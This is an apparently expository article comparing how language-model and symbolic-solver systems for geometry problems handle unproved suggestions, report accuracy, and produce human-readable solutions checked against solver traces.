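Xu and colleagues call the model's constructions and equations bridge actions. Removing them lowers the average by 19.3 points, which leaves the system hardly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, and much worse on conics. Bridge actions are also the steps that create open obligations. About a fifth of the correct answers therefore seem to depend on something the model added, and it isn't known how often the solver later proved it.

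Dropping the admission checks costs 7.5 points, and translating the problem in one pass, without the repairs, costs 9.6.

The comparison with the models alone is uneven. Each got one call with at most 4,096 tokens of output. Omni-Geo's model could write up to 36,864 tokens during the search, after several calls for the translation, and the solver had about ten minutes. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation. The models tested alone are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Still, Omni-Geo averaged 86.8% with the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, so it doesn't need a leading model to do well.

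Omni-Geo solved 21 of the 30 olympiad problems used to test AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry originally solved 25, and its symbolic engine combined with Wu's method also solved 21. Omni-Geo's advantages are that it handles school problems too and needed no training on geometry.

### Checking a suggestion before or after using it

Other systems also send information back and forth between a language model and a solver, but they treat an unproved suggestion differently.

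| System | What the model suggests | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Geo | Theorems, points, equations | The solver may use an unproved equation but marks it as open |
| SD-GPS | Extra lemmas | The solver must verify a lemma before using it |
| BiNSGPS | Extra facts | The solver uses them unless it finds a contradiction |
| o1 with a verifier | A complete proof | A program reports the first error, and the model tries again |

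SD-GPS, the system in *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (June 2026), calls its language model only when the solver can make no further progress. The model then suggests lemmas, and the solver discards any that it can't prove from known facts or that don't bring the goal closer. Accepted lemmas apply only to the current problem.

This is the safest of the designs, but the lemmas added little. The system gained 6.9 points on Geometry3K after its training, of which 5 came from repairing faulty translations and 1.9 from the lemmas. A small gain makes sense, because a solver that can prove a lemma might have found it anyway with a longer search. The paper describes the lemma step as a limited way to make suggestions, not a replacement for certifying proofs.

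*BiNSGPS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model do more. When the solver finds a contradiction, the model corrects the translation. In one problem, the translation named a rhombus ABCD although B was the point where its diagonals crossed, so the model renamed the corners. When the solver is stuck, the model adds facts of its own. A filter checks their format, and the solver returns them to the model only if they lead to a conflict.

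On Geometry3K, the system scored 73.3% without this help, 80.4% with corrections only, 77.6% with added facts only and 90.5% with both. Its multiple-choice score of 95.2% needs more caution because the options can influence the reasoning. If the solver's value matches none of the options, the model sees them and revises the solution.

A consistent set of facts can still be wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' failures, the task is to find w from a parallelogram labelled 4w − 7, 2w + 3, 3b + 1 and 2b + 5. The model attached labels to the wrong segments and got these equations:

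- 4w − 7 = 3b + 1
- 2w + 3 = 2b + 5

They give w = 5, which is correct. The mistake did not change the answer because all four expressions equal 13 when w = 5 and b = 4, so any way of pairing them gives the same w and no contradiction for the solver to report.

### Letting o1 try again

In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification*, Sultan, Stern and Shahaf (2025) had language models write whole proofs as lists of theorems. The models worked on 50 FormalGeo7K problems, ten at each of five difficulty levels, with correct formal descriptions and no diagrams.

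OpenAI's o1 produced a valid proof for 10% of them on its first attempt, after seeing five randomly chosen solved problems. The researchers then replaced the random examples with similar problems, which they found by hiding names and numbers and comparing what was left. They also gave o1 a shorter list of theorems, taken from the proofs of similar problems. With both changes, its first attempts succeeded 48% of the time.

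A symbolic verifier then checked each proof and reported the first error. In a typical message, it reported that a proof treated a triangle as right-angled without first showing that it had a 90° angle. In another case, o1 answered 55° for an angle, and the verifier reported that the proof didn't determine the value. With up to 15 attempts per problem, o1 reached 80%. With feedback, random examples and the full list of theorems, it reached only 52%. For GPT-5, the full method raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

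With feedback but random examples, o1 found the right number for 45 of the 50 problems but a valid proof for only 26. Many of its errors were in the notation, and a proof could fail because it named a theorem's inputs incorrectly, even if the idea was sound. Sultan and colleagues' verifier also can't work out an angle from its cosine. A human marker might therefore have accepted more than 26 proofs, which would narrow the gap between answer and process correctness.

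### A checked solution that a person can read

None of these accuracy scores measures readability. Xu and colleagues do not report testing Omni-Geo's output on readers, and a proof in Sultan and colleagues' experiment is still a list of theorems. Two other systems turn the solver's record into a solution meant for people to read.

*AutoGPS* (Ping, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does not use a language model at this stage. Its solver stores each deduction with its premises and theorem, then uses a form of trace-back, as AlphaGeometry does, to print only the smallest set of deductions that leads to the answer. This cut the average solution from 237 steps to about 17.

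Their printed example has a triangle MOP, with N on MO, Q on MP and NQ parallel to OP. Given MN = 6, NO = 3.6 and MQ = 5, the task is to find PQ. The solution has 16 steps. One reads, in slightly tidier notation:

> Corresponding angles: NQ ∥ OP ⟹ ∠MNQ = ∠MOP, ∠MPO = ∠MQN

The others prove that two triangles are similar and then solve for PQ. Half of the 16 steps only substitute values, join equalities or solve equations, including one that just adds 6 and 3.6. A pupil could write:

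> NQ is parallel to OP, so it divides the other two sides in the same ratio. 5/PQ = 6/3.6, so PQ = 3.

The pupil's version is easier to read, but each of the 16 steps can be traced to an operation the solver performed. Printing the record directly avoids rewriting errors but leaves the reader with more work.

Ping and colleagues asked three experts to judge solutions to 100 problems that AutoGPS and three language models had all answered correctly. The experts accepted every step in 99% of AutoGPS's solutions and in 67% to 71% of the models'. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-78B and GPT-4o, all from 2025 or earlier. In the one AutoGPS solution that failed, the system mistranslated the figure but still reached the right answer.

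BiNSGPS does use a language model to rewrite the solver's record. In a separate human check of 100 problems, 96% of its solutions had only valid steps, compared with 78% for Qwen3-VL-Plus alone. These results don't show that the rewriting caused the difference between 99% and 96%, because the problems and systems were different, BiNSGPS also uses unproved facts, and a gap of three solutions in 100 could easily be chance. Neither study tested whether pupils understood the solutions or had the experts compare the text with the solver's record.

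Such a comparison would find differences that checking the steps would miss. In one BiNSGPS example, the task is to find the area between a regular pentagon and its inscribed circle, which has radius 21. The solver was stuck until the model supplied the pentagon's area as 5 · 21² · tan 36°. The finished text derives this formula from the pentagon's perimeter. The formula and the derivation are correct, but a reader would think that the solver had derived the formula, when it had simply accepted it.

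### Checking the text against the trace

Rewriting can drop a condition, swap two letters, add a reason that the solver never used or present an assumption as a proved fact. The last error would be easy to make with an Omni-Geo trace. In the made-up triangle problem, a fluent writer might turn step 3 into "AM is the height, so the area is ½ · 6 · 4," which leaves out the open obligation.

Templates reduce this risk. *Euclid-Omni* puts each formal statement into a fixed sentence, such as "x is the circumcenter of abc", and then uses a language model to make the result fluent. *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) uses a model to put formal proofs into words one step at a time and then summarise them. In both methods, the final rewriting can still introduce errors.

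A valid formal proof translated back from the finished text doesn't show that the text is correct, because the translator may repair the argument on the way. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example from algebra, in which a wrong proof misstated how many times two roots of a polynomial occur. When ChatGPT-6 translated the proof into Lean, it found the correct values and wrote a valid proof. In another example, it replaced a correct argument with a different correct one. The Lean code passed in both cases, but that didn't show that the written argument was right.

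It would be safer to compare the text and the trace one sentence at a time:

1. The writer attaches the numbers of the relevant trace steps to each sentence.
2. A second model translates each sentence into a formal fact without seeing the trace.
3. A program compares the facts, including the names of the points and the premises.
4. The solver tries to prove any statement that has no match in the trace. If it fails, the sentence comes out.
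5. The program confirms that the text mentions every open obligation behind the answer.

Parts of this already exist. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* describes PISTIS, a system for Euclidean geometry that splits a written proof into segments before formalising it, so that the formal version follows the same argument. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates written reasoning into a checkable language and uses a language model to rate the translation's faithfulness from 1 to 10. That rating depends on another model, while step 3 above compares symbols directly.

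False alarms would be a problem. *LeanSide*, which checks students' proofs, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong and another 4 as incomplete. Checking sentences against a solver's trace is easier because the checker only has to match known facts, but it could still reject a correct sentence because of its wording. None of the geometry systems described here is reported to include a sentence-by-sentence check of this kind.

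For the triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6, the check would flag "AM is the height" because the trace contains no such fact. The solver could then prove it from 4² + 3² = 5², which would also close the open obligation. With AC = 7, the solver would fail to prove the sentence, which would expose the mistake before a pupil copied it.
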